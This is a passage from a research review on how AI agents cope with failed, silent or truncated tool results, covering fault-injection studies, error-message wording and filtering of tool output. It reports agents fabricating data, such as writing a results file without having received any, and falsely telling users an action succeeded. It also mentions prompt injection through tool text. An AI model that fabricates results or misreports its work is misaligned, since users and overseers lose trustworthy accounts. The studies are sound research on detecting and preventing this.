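| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of reported errors overall and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded (first row), so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. If false alarms were equally likely in every run, the true detection rates would be about 44% for silent errors and 88% for reported ones.

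Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they noticed the problem and 55.7% of runs where they didn't, but this comparison mixes faults of very different difficulty. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool, yet often couldn't finish the task without it. They often missed a wrong value, but this did little harm to measured recovery because the fault changed only the text returned to the agent, not the underlying records, so an agent could give the user a false account balance and still count as having recovered.

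When Kraishan compared runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high for agents that noticed the fault. When he also accounted for the model, they were 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Noticing a fault may well help, but the agent also needs to know what went wrong and have some way to work around it. Similarly, in *BenchTrace* (2026), a test of how agents reflect on earlier failures, detecting a past failure did not by itself make agents better at avoiding it later. Agents did better when they also located the failure and correctly diagnosed its cause.

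The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rates were about the same. This seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that written reasoning reduces fabrication. One possible explanation is that Kraishan's measure counts only what the agent wrote in response. A reasoning model may spot a problem privately and change course without mentioning it.

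### Stronger models and working tools

None of the models in Kraishan's study was among the strongest of 2026. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested larger models on 400 tasks, many of which had a substitute for the failing tool. Faults were either reported or silent, and either temporary or permanent. Silent faults returned correctly formatted data with the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. The table shows success rates for two of the models, with a standard prompt and with one written to alert them to possible tool failures.

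| Model and prompt | No fault | Reported, temporary | Reported, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.00% | 49.00% | 27.00% | 5.75% | 6.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware | 76.25% | 75.50% | 39.50% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.00% | 6.75% | 9.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, failure-aware | 68.75% | 65.25% | 42.50% | 43.25% | 34.00% |

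With the standard prompt, both models almost always failed after a silent fault, even though a second call would have fixed many of these faults. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found in *ToolRobustBench* that faults in tool output did more damage than faults in the tool's description, the user's request or the running environment.

Bad search results can be worse than none. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents a search tool that returned the right pages, unrelated pages or no evidence. On questions that require combining facts from several pages, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with the right pages, 52.7 without evidence and 2.8 with unrelated pages. Some of that drop may come from agents honestly reporting that they found nothing useful, which would also score zero because the score measures overlap with the correct answer. When only the early results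 were misleading, Qwen2.5 7B recovered most of its score, reaching 39.1 compared with 44.8 when the search tool always worked.

Making agents more suspicious of their tools, the obvious response to these failures, risks making them too suspicious. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models with tools that worked. In 750 tasks, the model had to use a value from the tool that differed from what it was likely to remember. The best model, Grok 4.3, did so in 86.33% of tasks. In most failures, the model never called the tool. Models added invented details to the tool's result in at most 2.42% of tasks. This suggests that the much higher fabrication rates in the other experiments come mainly from the faults, although the studies define fabrication differently.

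Models were most likely to ignore a result when they already had a plausible answer. Soni excluded two models that called tools for almost everything and found that the median model ignored 12.24% of results in finance, where models may remember old share prices, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Rejecting a number because it conflicts with memory is the wrong response here, although it is the right one to the broken calculator, and an agent can't tell from the number alone which situation it is in.

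### Asking the agent to check itself

Extra instructions did little to help agents with silent faults in two studies. Kraishan told agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent errors barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%, though he tested only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly on faults with a visible error. It did not fall on truncated data (38% to 40%), where an agent that thinks it has the whole table has no reason to think the instruction applies.

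The data-processing inequality implies that rereading a truncated table gives an agent no new information about the missing rows. Kaynar and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that models often made their answers worse when they corrected themselves without outside evidence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the same kind of multi-page questions that Zhang and colleagues used. For questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong, but often did harm when at least half were right.

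The failure-aware prompt in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is a clear exception, since it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. The type of fault may explain why. A negative stock count is impossible, so a model that looks for problems can find this one in the text. Many of Kraishan's wrong values were plausible, and half of a sales table looks like a complete but smaller one.

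Sethi and colleagues had the most success when they required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer and gave it a list of cases that count as failures, such as empty or redacted results. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. With an instruction to verify the result but no named way to report failure, the rate was 6.54%. They also examined nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none of the standard prompts includes instructions for handling a failed tool. The status line is easy to add and worth trying, but every tool in this experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often the line leads a model to reject good data.

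### Evidence that arrives too late

An agent that repeats a planted falsehood may never have seen evidence against it, so the repetition alone doesn't show that the agent ignored evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied cases such as a booking system that returns "success" without changing the flight. The agent can discover the failure if it chooses to read the reservation again, but by then it may have told the customer that the flight has changed.

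Among 1,191 runs with planted faults, He and colleagues identified 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence also appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in the other 27, so only the 17 can count as cases of relying on a fault despite timely evidence. If agents check too late, the harness can read the reservation back automatically after every change, but that won't help an agent that has already seen the unchanged reservation and still reports success.

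### How far the results reach

The pooled percentages in these studies depend on which faults the researchers chose to plant. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, about 15% of runs were assigned truncated data. If half had been, the same agents would have fabricated in about 26% of runs instead of 17.3%. These percentages don't measure how often real services fail silently. Researchers have begun to study that with an audit of 15 real APIs and records of false success claims in ordinary runs.

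Most of the models were also small or mid-sized, and several dated from 2024. Even the larger ones that Zhu and colleagues tested were no longer the strongest by late 2026. DeepSeek-V4's very low fabrication rate on most faults suggests that better models may largely stop making up answers when a fault is visible. But DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data, where even a careful reader often could not have detected the fault.

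## Experiments on the wording, position and labelling of tool errors

Some experiments keep the failure the same and change the message about it, whereas fault-injection experiments mostly compare different faults. Agents recover more often when the message includes something they could do instead, but a fuller description of the failure seems to add little. The position of the message can also have a large effect, though this varies between models.

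### One error in five forms

Every message in an agent's conversation has a label showing whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. Harnesses normally return an error in a tool message, and Woo and colleagues compared this with four alternatives. Suppose an agent asks for the status of flight KX204 and the tool returns "HTTP 503: Service Unavailable", which usually means that the service is down for a short time. The alternatives add one or both of these texts:

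- The advice: "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."
- The note: "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called get_flight_status with flight=KX204 and it failed with: HTTP 503: Service Unavailable."

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Plain | The user's request, the failed call, and a tool message with the 503 error |
| Advice | The same, with the advice at the end of the tool message |
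| Replacement | Only the user's request, with the note and the advice at the end of it |
| Follow-up | The request, the failed call and the 503 error, then a new user message with the note and the advice |
| Separate replacement | The request, then a new user message with the note and the advice |

The advice depends on the error. If the error names a value to change, the advice is to call again with the corrected value. If the service denies access, the advice is to stop and tell the user. Errors without a clear remedy, such as a missing file, get no advice.

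The first experiment tested eight models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. The table shows how often some of these models took the correct action after each type of error, which was to repeat the call after a temporary error and to stop after a permanent one.

| Model | Repeated: plain | Repeated: advice | Repeated: replacement | Stopped: plain | Stopped: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
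| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The same sentence of advice raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 0% to 8% when it was in the tool message, but to 100% when the harness moved both it and the note to the user's message.

The advice names the correct action, so a model can score highly by following it without working out what went wrong. A version of the replacement without advice comes closer to testing diagnosis. With it, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the call after every temporary error but stopped after only 30% of permanent ones, compared with 100% in the plain form. The note seems to have encouraged it to try again whatever the error was. Gemma 4 12B repeated the call after 95% of temporary errors and stopped after all the permanent ones.

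### Why Llama models kept calling

Llama models handled permanent errors much worse with the replacement form. In a second experiment, of 13 models, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors in the plain form, 2% in the replacement form and 100% in the follow-up form. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B never stopped with the replacement form but stopped in 98% of cases with the follow-up form.

The replacement deletes the model's own failed call. This leaves a request that the model has apparently not acted on yet, and the usual next step in such a conversation is to call a tool. Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this explanation. Even with the stronger wording "Do not call any tool again", the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases. It also never stopped when the note came in a new user message but the failed call was missing. With the failed call in place and a new user message after it, the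 model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. With three failed calls in a row, it stopped in 58 of 60.

Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour therefore seems to depend more on the structure of the conversation than on the content of the messages. Woo and colleagues caution that these tests don't establish what happens inside the model. The pattern was also specific to Llama. Averaged over all models, the follow-up form beat the replacement by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Without the two Llama models just described, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2.

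### Should failed calls stay in the context?

Developers disagree about what to do with a failed call once it is in the history, and Woo and colleagues summarise their positions. Yichao Ji, writing in 2025 about the agent Manus, argued that failed actions should stay so that the model can see what went wrong and avoid repeating it. Ji also favoured adding to the history without changing earlier entries, so that the software running the model can reuse its earlier computation. Anthropic's feature for clearing old tool results doesn't directly contradict Ji, because its purpose is to save space as the context window fills up.

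The best argument for removing failed calls from the context comes from a 2026 study by Esmail Gumaan of very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Woo and colleagues report that in this study, a record of the failed call raised the probability that a model would repeat the call from 0.06 to 0.54. A model that continues text may copy a call simply because it is in the context. Yet Gumaan also found that models repeated the call most often when they retried from a context without the failed attempt. A description of the failure, written by the harness, removed 76% of the copying effect, which suggests leaving the failed call in place and explaining it.

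Woo and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce a failed call with and without the failed exchange in its history. In larger models, including the exchange made the same call less likely on average, but more likely in about 12% of cases.

They also inserted errors into histories from six real coding sessions. Here both forms put the same note in a new user message, so they differed only in whether the failed exchange stayed. Qwen3.6-27B chose the correct next action in 57.8% of cases with the exchange and 45.6% without it. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. If responses that mixed the correct call with other calls count as wrong, the gap for Qwen3.6-27B shrinks to 44.4% against 37.8%, which could also be chance. Both models did far worse with the plain error, at about 23% and 21%, so adding the note and advice mattered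 more than keeping or removing the exchange.

Keeping the exchange did not save computation at the next step. The software processed a median of 171 new tokens with the follow-up form and 94 with the replacement. The savings Ji describes would have to come later in the run, and the experiment didn't measure those.

It seems safer to keep a failed call at least until the agent has chosen its next action, and to put the explanation of the failure after the call. Removing the call has little benefit in the models tested and can stop a Llama model from giving up when it should. The experiments changed only the latest failure, so they didn't test the effect of clearing results from much earlier in a run.

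### Effects on whole tasks

A better next action doesn't guarantee a finished task. To test this, Woo and colleagues built the follow-up form into the software that runs the model. They used it on the simplest of the four levels of complexity in ToolMaze, the set of multi-step tasks from Zhu and colleagues' *When Tools Fail*, and counted only reported errors.

The follow-up form raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Nearly all of the smaller models' gain came from temporary errors, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. To pass on a temporary error, the model itself has to call the failed tool again and complete the required steps. For permanent errors, the smaller models' pass rate rose only from 48.3% to 51.0%. A pass there means the model stopped calling other tools, not that it completed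 the task.

The software had to recognise each error from its text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors. It gave no advice for 66.3% and the wrong advice for 3.9%. When the advice came from a program given the identity of each planted fault, the pass rate was 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 points higher for the larger ones. That program put its advice in the tool message, which was a less effective position in the earlier experiments, so identifying the type of error probably matters more than the position of the message. A tool's developer often knows the type of error and could include it in the result.

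The follow-up form made no measurable difference on Kraishan's Loud/Quiet tasks (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger). Those tasks are scored on the final state after many turns, so one better decision may not change the result. The software also classed a missing tool as an error without a clear remedy and gave no advice about it.

The effect was easier to see in a small test with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service, process it and write a results file, but the service denied it access. Without the follow-up message, the agent wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, and the contents must have been made up because it never received any data. With the message, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

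Two risks limit where designers should use this form. Advice to retry is unsafe for a tool that might make a payment twice. The form also copies a tool's error text into a user message, which models tend to treat as having more authority than tool output. An attacker who controls that text could use it to give the agent instructions.

### Telling the agent what it could do instead

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) varied which parts of an error message their agents received. The agents played 50 short text adventures, submitting a plan of up to four commands and revising it if the game rejected one. In one game, the agent planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The plain message reported only that command 1, counting from 0, was not allowed. Fuller versions added the location of the error and the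 rejected command, "open chest", and some also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including "take spork from type 4 chest".

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: games won | Llama 3.1 8B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
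| The same, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives, and putting the information in labelled fields instead of prose made almost no difference. When the models got only the plain message, neither won more games with eight attempts than with four on a subset of 15 games.

The list helps so much partly because the games are small. The quests take two steps, and a list of 12 commands may well include the one the agent needs next. Few real tools can list every valid action, though many could list the valid names for a field.

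*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests a similar idea on silent faults. A program looks for regularities in tool results from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive. If a later result breaks one, the program leaves the result unchanged and attaches a note that names the broken regularity and lists tools the agent could use to recover. Panthi and Abdelfattah call this note a receipt, but it reports a suspected problem, whereas the receipt in the customer export reports that a job was accepted.

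On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, these notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across two DeepSeek V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models. Further tests suggested that the gain came from the list of tools in the notes rather than the explanation of what was wrong. Notes without the list did no better than no notes, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. A general warning with the list did about as well as a specific one, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 18 points.

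The notes can also do harm. On tasks without a fault, false alarms appeared to rescue five runs and spoil five others. When Panthi and Abdelfattah planted faults modelled on real incidents, the program detected only about 46% of them. It caught 83% of the faults in structured values such as numbers, but 22% of those hidden in plausible text.

Richer feedback isn't always worth the effort. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, had six models translate questions into Cypher, a query language for graph databases, and correct the queries that failed. Across 2,471 queries, replacing explanations written by a language model with the database's raw error messages barely lowered quality. Using the same number of model calls for several independent attempts instead lowered quality by 10% to 11%, so the raw errors evidently gave the models useful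 information. A database error often identifies the faulty part of a query, and the model may already be good enough at Cypher to fix it. By contrast, an agent in a text adventure can't deduce what is in a room from a message that its command isn't allowed.

### Public services that ignore part of a request

An error message can only help an agent if the tool returns one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how 15 public research APIs respond to plausible mistakes. An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a service. Eleven of the 15 answered at least one mistaken request with a normal-looking result and HTTP 200, the code for success.

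Ten of the APIs ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times as many as the 4,225 it returned with the correct filter. Three APIs ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. The tests show that such failures are easy to cause in real services, but they did not measure how often agents make the mistakes that trigger them.

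A count of 2,921,148 isn't obviously wrong to an agent that doesn't know the answer. Dip and colleagues therefore have the harness send extra queries and compare the results. Their main check uses the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 160 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A working API returns 90 for the samples that passed, 70 for those that didn't and 160 for all tumour samples, so the first two counts add up to the third. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 160 each time, so the first two counts add up to 320 instead of 160. The harness repeats this check for every condition in the query.

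Another check is to change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. If it doesn't, the API has probably ignored the filter. This caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. A simpler check is to reject any filter name missing from the API's published list before sending the request. None of these checks can detect an API whose wrong answers are consistent with each other. On a live database, the total may also change between queries.

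### Warnings and permission to give no answer

Dip and colleagues then tested what agents do with the results of the main check. Seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, had to count records in a catalogue that returned wrong counts without reporting an error. The table shows average results under six types of fault and the rate of correct answers when the catalogue worked.

| Harness response to a failed check | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct when the catalogue worked |
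|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to give no answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Count withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had very little effect, even though the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 on fault-free tasks, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. But the tasks required a number in a fixed format, and the agents supplied one. Once the prompt allowed them to say that the count "cannot be determined", most of them did. This fits Sethi and colleagues' finding that giving agents a named way to report failure reduces fabrication.

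Permission alone can't explain the whole drop, because the added text also warned that APIs can silently ignore part of a request and told the agent to check each response. When agents had the same text without the result of the check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. The agents apparently needed both evidence of a problem and an acceptable way to report it. Even with both, 0% to 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model.

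Withholding the count works more consistently because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The harness repeats a query that fails the check and removes the number if the query fails again. If the agent still reports an unverified count, the harness rejects the answer up to twice and then responds that the count cannot be determined. No model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers under this rule.

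In the same experiment, 72.2% of answers were still wrong with the notes from *Outcome Monitors*. The notes appeared in only 3.5% of the runs with a fault. They rely on regularities in the result itself, and a count of 160 looks as plausible as a count of 90.

### Correct answers lost by abstaining

Allowing the agents to give no answer also made them abstain when their count was right. Correct answers under faults fell from 14.1% with a warning alone to 5.0% with this option added, so the agents lost about one correct answer for every six wrong ones they avoided. Most of the lost answers probably came from one type of fault, in which the catalogue ignored the word "not". That fault broke the harness's extra queries but often left the agent's own count correct, so the warning was misleading.

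On these faults, permission is worth giving if a wrong answer does at least about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. The trade-off is less favourable for faults the check wasn't designed for. Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Withholding reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also reduced correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, so roughly one correct answer was lost for every two wrong ones avoided.

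Faults were also far more common in the experiment than they probably are in most real services. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs with a fault and no check, but only 2.3% with a warning and permission to abstain. But when the catalogue worked, Sol's rate of correct answers fell from 98.6% to 86.1%. If 1% of tasks had a fault, permission would prevent about 9 wrong answers in every 1,000 tasks and lose about 124 correct ones. The reason for the fall is unclear. The check shouldn't produce warnings when the catalogue works, and company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs. With the count withheld, Sol answered every task correctly when the catalogue worked and gave no wrong answers when it didn't.

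Instead of withholding a count, a harness could try to recover the correct one. On the original faults, a version that recalculated the count by a different method gave 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. On the new faults, nearly half of its answers were wrong, and it had marked many of those as verified.

Agents recovered much more often when the rejection included the correct option. In tests on nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models documentation with one wrong filter name. Without a check, the agents gave the correct count in 3.5% of runs. When the harness rejected unknown names, listed the valid ones and applied the other checks, the rate rose to 69.5%. The rate averaged 91% for the five APIs whose list contained the name the agent needed, and 42% for the other four, where the agent had to write the filter in a special query language that the list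 didn't explain.

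## Comparisons of full, shortened and filtered tool output

Harnesses also shorten or filter results that contain no error, either because the results are long or because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Agents usually solve about as many tasks with old results removed, as long as the user's request stays in the context. The savings are less reliable, partly because agents often retrieve the removed material again. Security filters vary enormously in how much harmless text they remove.

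### Four methods applied to a test log

Suppose an agent tests a billing program and gets a log of 2,000 lines, or about 20,000 tokens. The last line is "1 failed, 1,211 passed". The cause of the failure appears only on line 1,430: "ImportError: install lxml before running the invoice tests".

Truncation cuts any output above a length limit. In a version tested by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Context Has a Price*, when an output is longer than 2,000 characters, the harness keeps the first 1,400 and the last 400 and adds a note about the cut.

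Line selection keeps the lines that are relevant to the agent's current question. In *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent attaches a question to its tool call. A small model scores every token for relevance to the question, averages the scores within each line, and keeps the lines whose average is above a threshold. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the full output.

Observation masking shows the agent the full tool result, then replaces it some steps later with a short placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The agent's calls and written reasoning stay in the history.

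A security filter looks for text that seems to give the agent orders, because attackers hide commands in web pages, emails and other data that agents read. Some filters delete the suspect passage, while others withhold the whole result.

| Method | What the agent reads at first | What stays in its context | How it could miss line 1,430 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | About 45 lines from the two ends | The same lines | The line is in the middle |
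| Line selection | A few lines that match its question | The same lines | It asked about the login tests |
| Masking | The whole log | A placeholder, after some more steps | It needs the line later and didn't write it down |
| Security filter | The log without suspected commands | The same text | The filter takes "install lxml" for an attack |

Of the four methods, only masking always shows the agent line 1,430 at least once. After truncation, the agent knows from the last line that a test failed but not why.

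### Cutting by position and selecting by relevance

Cutting tool output by position often removes the lines that matter. *Squeez* (Kovács, 2026) presents a test of 618 tool outputs, including file contents, test results and server logs, each paired with a question and the lines needed to answer it. Keeping the first 10% of lines preserved 14% of the needed lines, keeping the last 10% preserved 5%, and keeping a random 10% preserved 10%. These are averages over many kinds of output, so the end of a test log may be more useful than the 5% average would imply.

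A small model that Kovács trained to filter tool output kept 86% of the needed lines while removing 92% of the text. When an output contained nothing relevant, the model correctly returned nothing in 80% of cases, compared with 7% for a model 18 times larger without this training. The test doesn't show how losing the missing 14% of needed lines affects an agent's work.

Yang and colleagues tested truncation on whole tasks. Qwen3.6-27B attempted 178 software repairs twice with full outputs and twice with truncated ones. It resolved 63.2% with full outputs and 61.2% with truncated ones, which is about the difference the researchers would expect between two evaluations of the same agent. With truncated outputs, the agent issued more commands, 60 per run instead of 52, and the runs cost about 4% to 6% more.

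Line selection has done better. Wang and colleagues tried *SWE-Pruner* on file reads in all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Model | Solved, full output | Solved, selected lines | Cost per task, full output | Cost per task, selected lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 72.0% | $0.504 | $0.369 |
| GLM 4.6 | 55.4% | 56.6% | $0.055 | $0.035 |

The gains of seven and six tasks could easily be due to chance, but the savings are large, and both agents needed fewer steps. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers also compared *SWE-Pruner* with cruder methods that deleted single tokens, retrieved chunks of code by similarity or wrote summaries. The agent solved 62% of these tasks with full output, 64% with *SWE-Pruner* and only 50% to 56% with the cruder methods. The gap between 62% and 56% is only three tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the main result. When answering questions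 about code instead of repairing it, GLM 4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with selected lines, though it still used fewer tokens.

Keeping only the lines relevant to the current question has two weaknesses. *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that the selector may keep a dense block of code but drop the surrounding structure needed to interpret it. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) notes that a later step may need a name that didn't look important when the output arrived.

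Later methods have the agent's own model select what to keep. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) drops the separate question and uses the agent's internal representations to choose lines. It reports a 3.8% higher success rate for MiMo-V2-Flash on SWE-bench Verified. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, the model writes code to filter search results before it reads them. This lowered the price-weighted token count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised it for Claude Opus 4.6, because writing the filter also uses tokens.

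### Masking old results

The best-known comparison of masking with summaries is *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025). They found that tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, so removing old results greatly shortens the history. They ran five model configurations on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 250 steps per task. They tested each configuration separately with the full history, with all but the latest ten tool results masked, and with older steps summarised.

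| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

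The percentages are tasks solved, and the dollar figures are average costs per task. Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations and was the cheapest method in four. It generally solved about as many tasks as summaries did. Summaries lost some of their advantage because writing them accounted for up to 7% of a task's cost and they sometimes made runs longer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took an average of 52 steps with summaries and 44 with masking.

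Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither masking nor summarising significantly reduces the solve rate, but their table shows one exception. The solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking fell by 4 percentage points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both drops were statistically significant. This matters in practice because that configuration had the highest solve rate of the three lower-cost ones.

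They also tried a hybrid that masks from the start and summarises the unmasked text only after many more steps. It cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. However, they tested it with one model on 50 tasks, and a version that summarised earlier raised the cost.

The number of results to keep also depends on the harness. With OpenHands, another coding harness, keeping the latest ten led to much worse performance, and masking performed as well as summarising only when the harness kept 58. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, where they take up space in the context window, while SWE-agent removes some of them.

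### When masking costs more than it saves

Yang and colleagues repeated the masking test in 2026, mostly with newer models, and found that the saving can turn into a loss. Providers usually store their computation for the start of a prompt and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Masking an old result changes the text in the middle of the history, so the provider has to recompute everything after it. Removing a result pays only if

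R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Here B is the number of tokens removed, S the number that come after them, R the number of requests remaining, and c the price of a cached token relative to a new one. If c is 0.1 and 10,000 tokens follow the 20,000-token test log, masking the log costs the equivalent of 9,000 new tokens once and saves 2,000 per request, so it pays off at the fifth request. Masking a 500-token result in the same position saves only 50 per request, so it takes 180 requests to break even.

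The usual method masks one more result at every step, which invalidates the cache. Yang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives on 201 SWE-bench Verified tasks. One waits for twenty results to accumulate and masks the oldest ten together, and the other masks only when the formula predicts a saving. The table shows the change in cost compared with no masking, first with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price and then with no discount.

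| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at every step | +116%, −19% | +87%, −25% | +76%, −24% |
| Ten results together | +5%, −22% | +12%, −4% | −14%, −33% |
| When the formula predicts a saving | +3%, −26% | +2%, −21% | +7%, −21% |

In the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, cached text costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal price, so the first figure in each cell is closer to what many developers would pay. The reversal also appeared in SWE-agent, the harness from *The Complexity Trap*, where step-by-step masking doubled the cost when cached text was discounted and cut it by 29% when it wasn't. The two studies used different models and calculated cost differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but developers can't assume that masking will halve their costs.

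The other half of the earlier finding, about the share of tasks resolved, held up better. Step-by-step masking lowered that share by 0.5 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and raised it by 2.0 for Qwen3-Coder. For GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs are very long, masking by the formula saved 13% even with cheap caching. It also raised the share resolved by 7.8 points, because fewer runs ran out of context.

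Agents also do more work when tool output is masked. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B needed 116 steps per run instead of 92 when the harness masked by the formula. Yang and colleagues calculated that masking would have saved 15% if the agent had taken the same actions, but with the extra steps, runs cost 9.6% more than without masking. In their other harness, most of the extra commands were further reads and searches. Only 12% of the text in tool results was provably out of date, for example because the agent had since edited the file, so a harness can't save much by removing only that text.

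The researchers tried to reduce repeated work by replacing old results with short extracts, including test outcomes and file paths, and giving the agent a command to restore the originals. On 78 tasks, the extracts cost 17.7% less than plain placeholders on the same schedule, but still 2.4% more than leaving all results in place. The agent did not use the command in any of its 156 runs.

### Clearing old search results

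Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar feature for the Claude models, called tool result clearing. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three latest tool uses. Clearing large amounts at a time, but rarely, should break the cache less often than masking at every step.

Anthropic reports that clearing tool output in this way improved performance by 29% on an internal evaluation of agents that search for information, and by 39% when combined with a tool for saving notes. Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the evaluation. In a separate test with 100 steps of web search, Anthropic found that clearing let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Some of the 29% improvement may also come from agents not running out of context, in which case shorter searches would gain less.

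*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) suggests that the benefit of masking also depends on the search tool and the model. Masking helped most when the tool found good evidence but the model had trouble ignoring the irrelevant text around it. A poor search tool found little evidence for masking to bring out, and masking could discard information that a strong model would have used.

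### Filters against malicious instructions

Security filters have to remove injected commands without removing ordinary data phrased as commands. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email titled "TODOs for the week". A filter that deleted every command would empty the list. The DataFilter model therefore reads the user's request together with the tool's data, and is trained to delete only commands that don't belong to the task.

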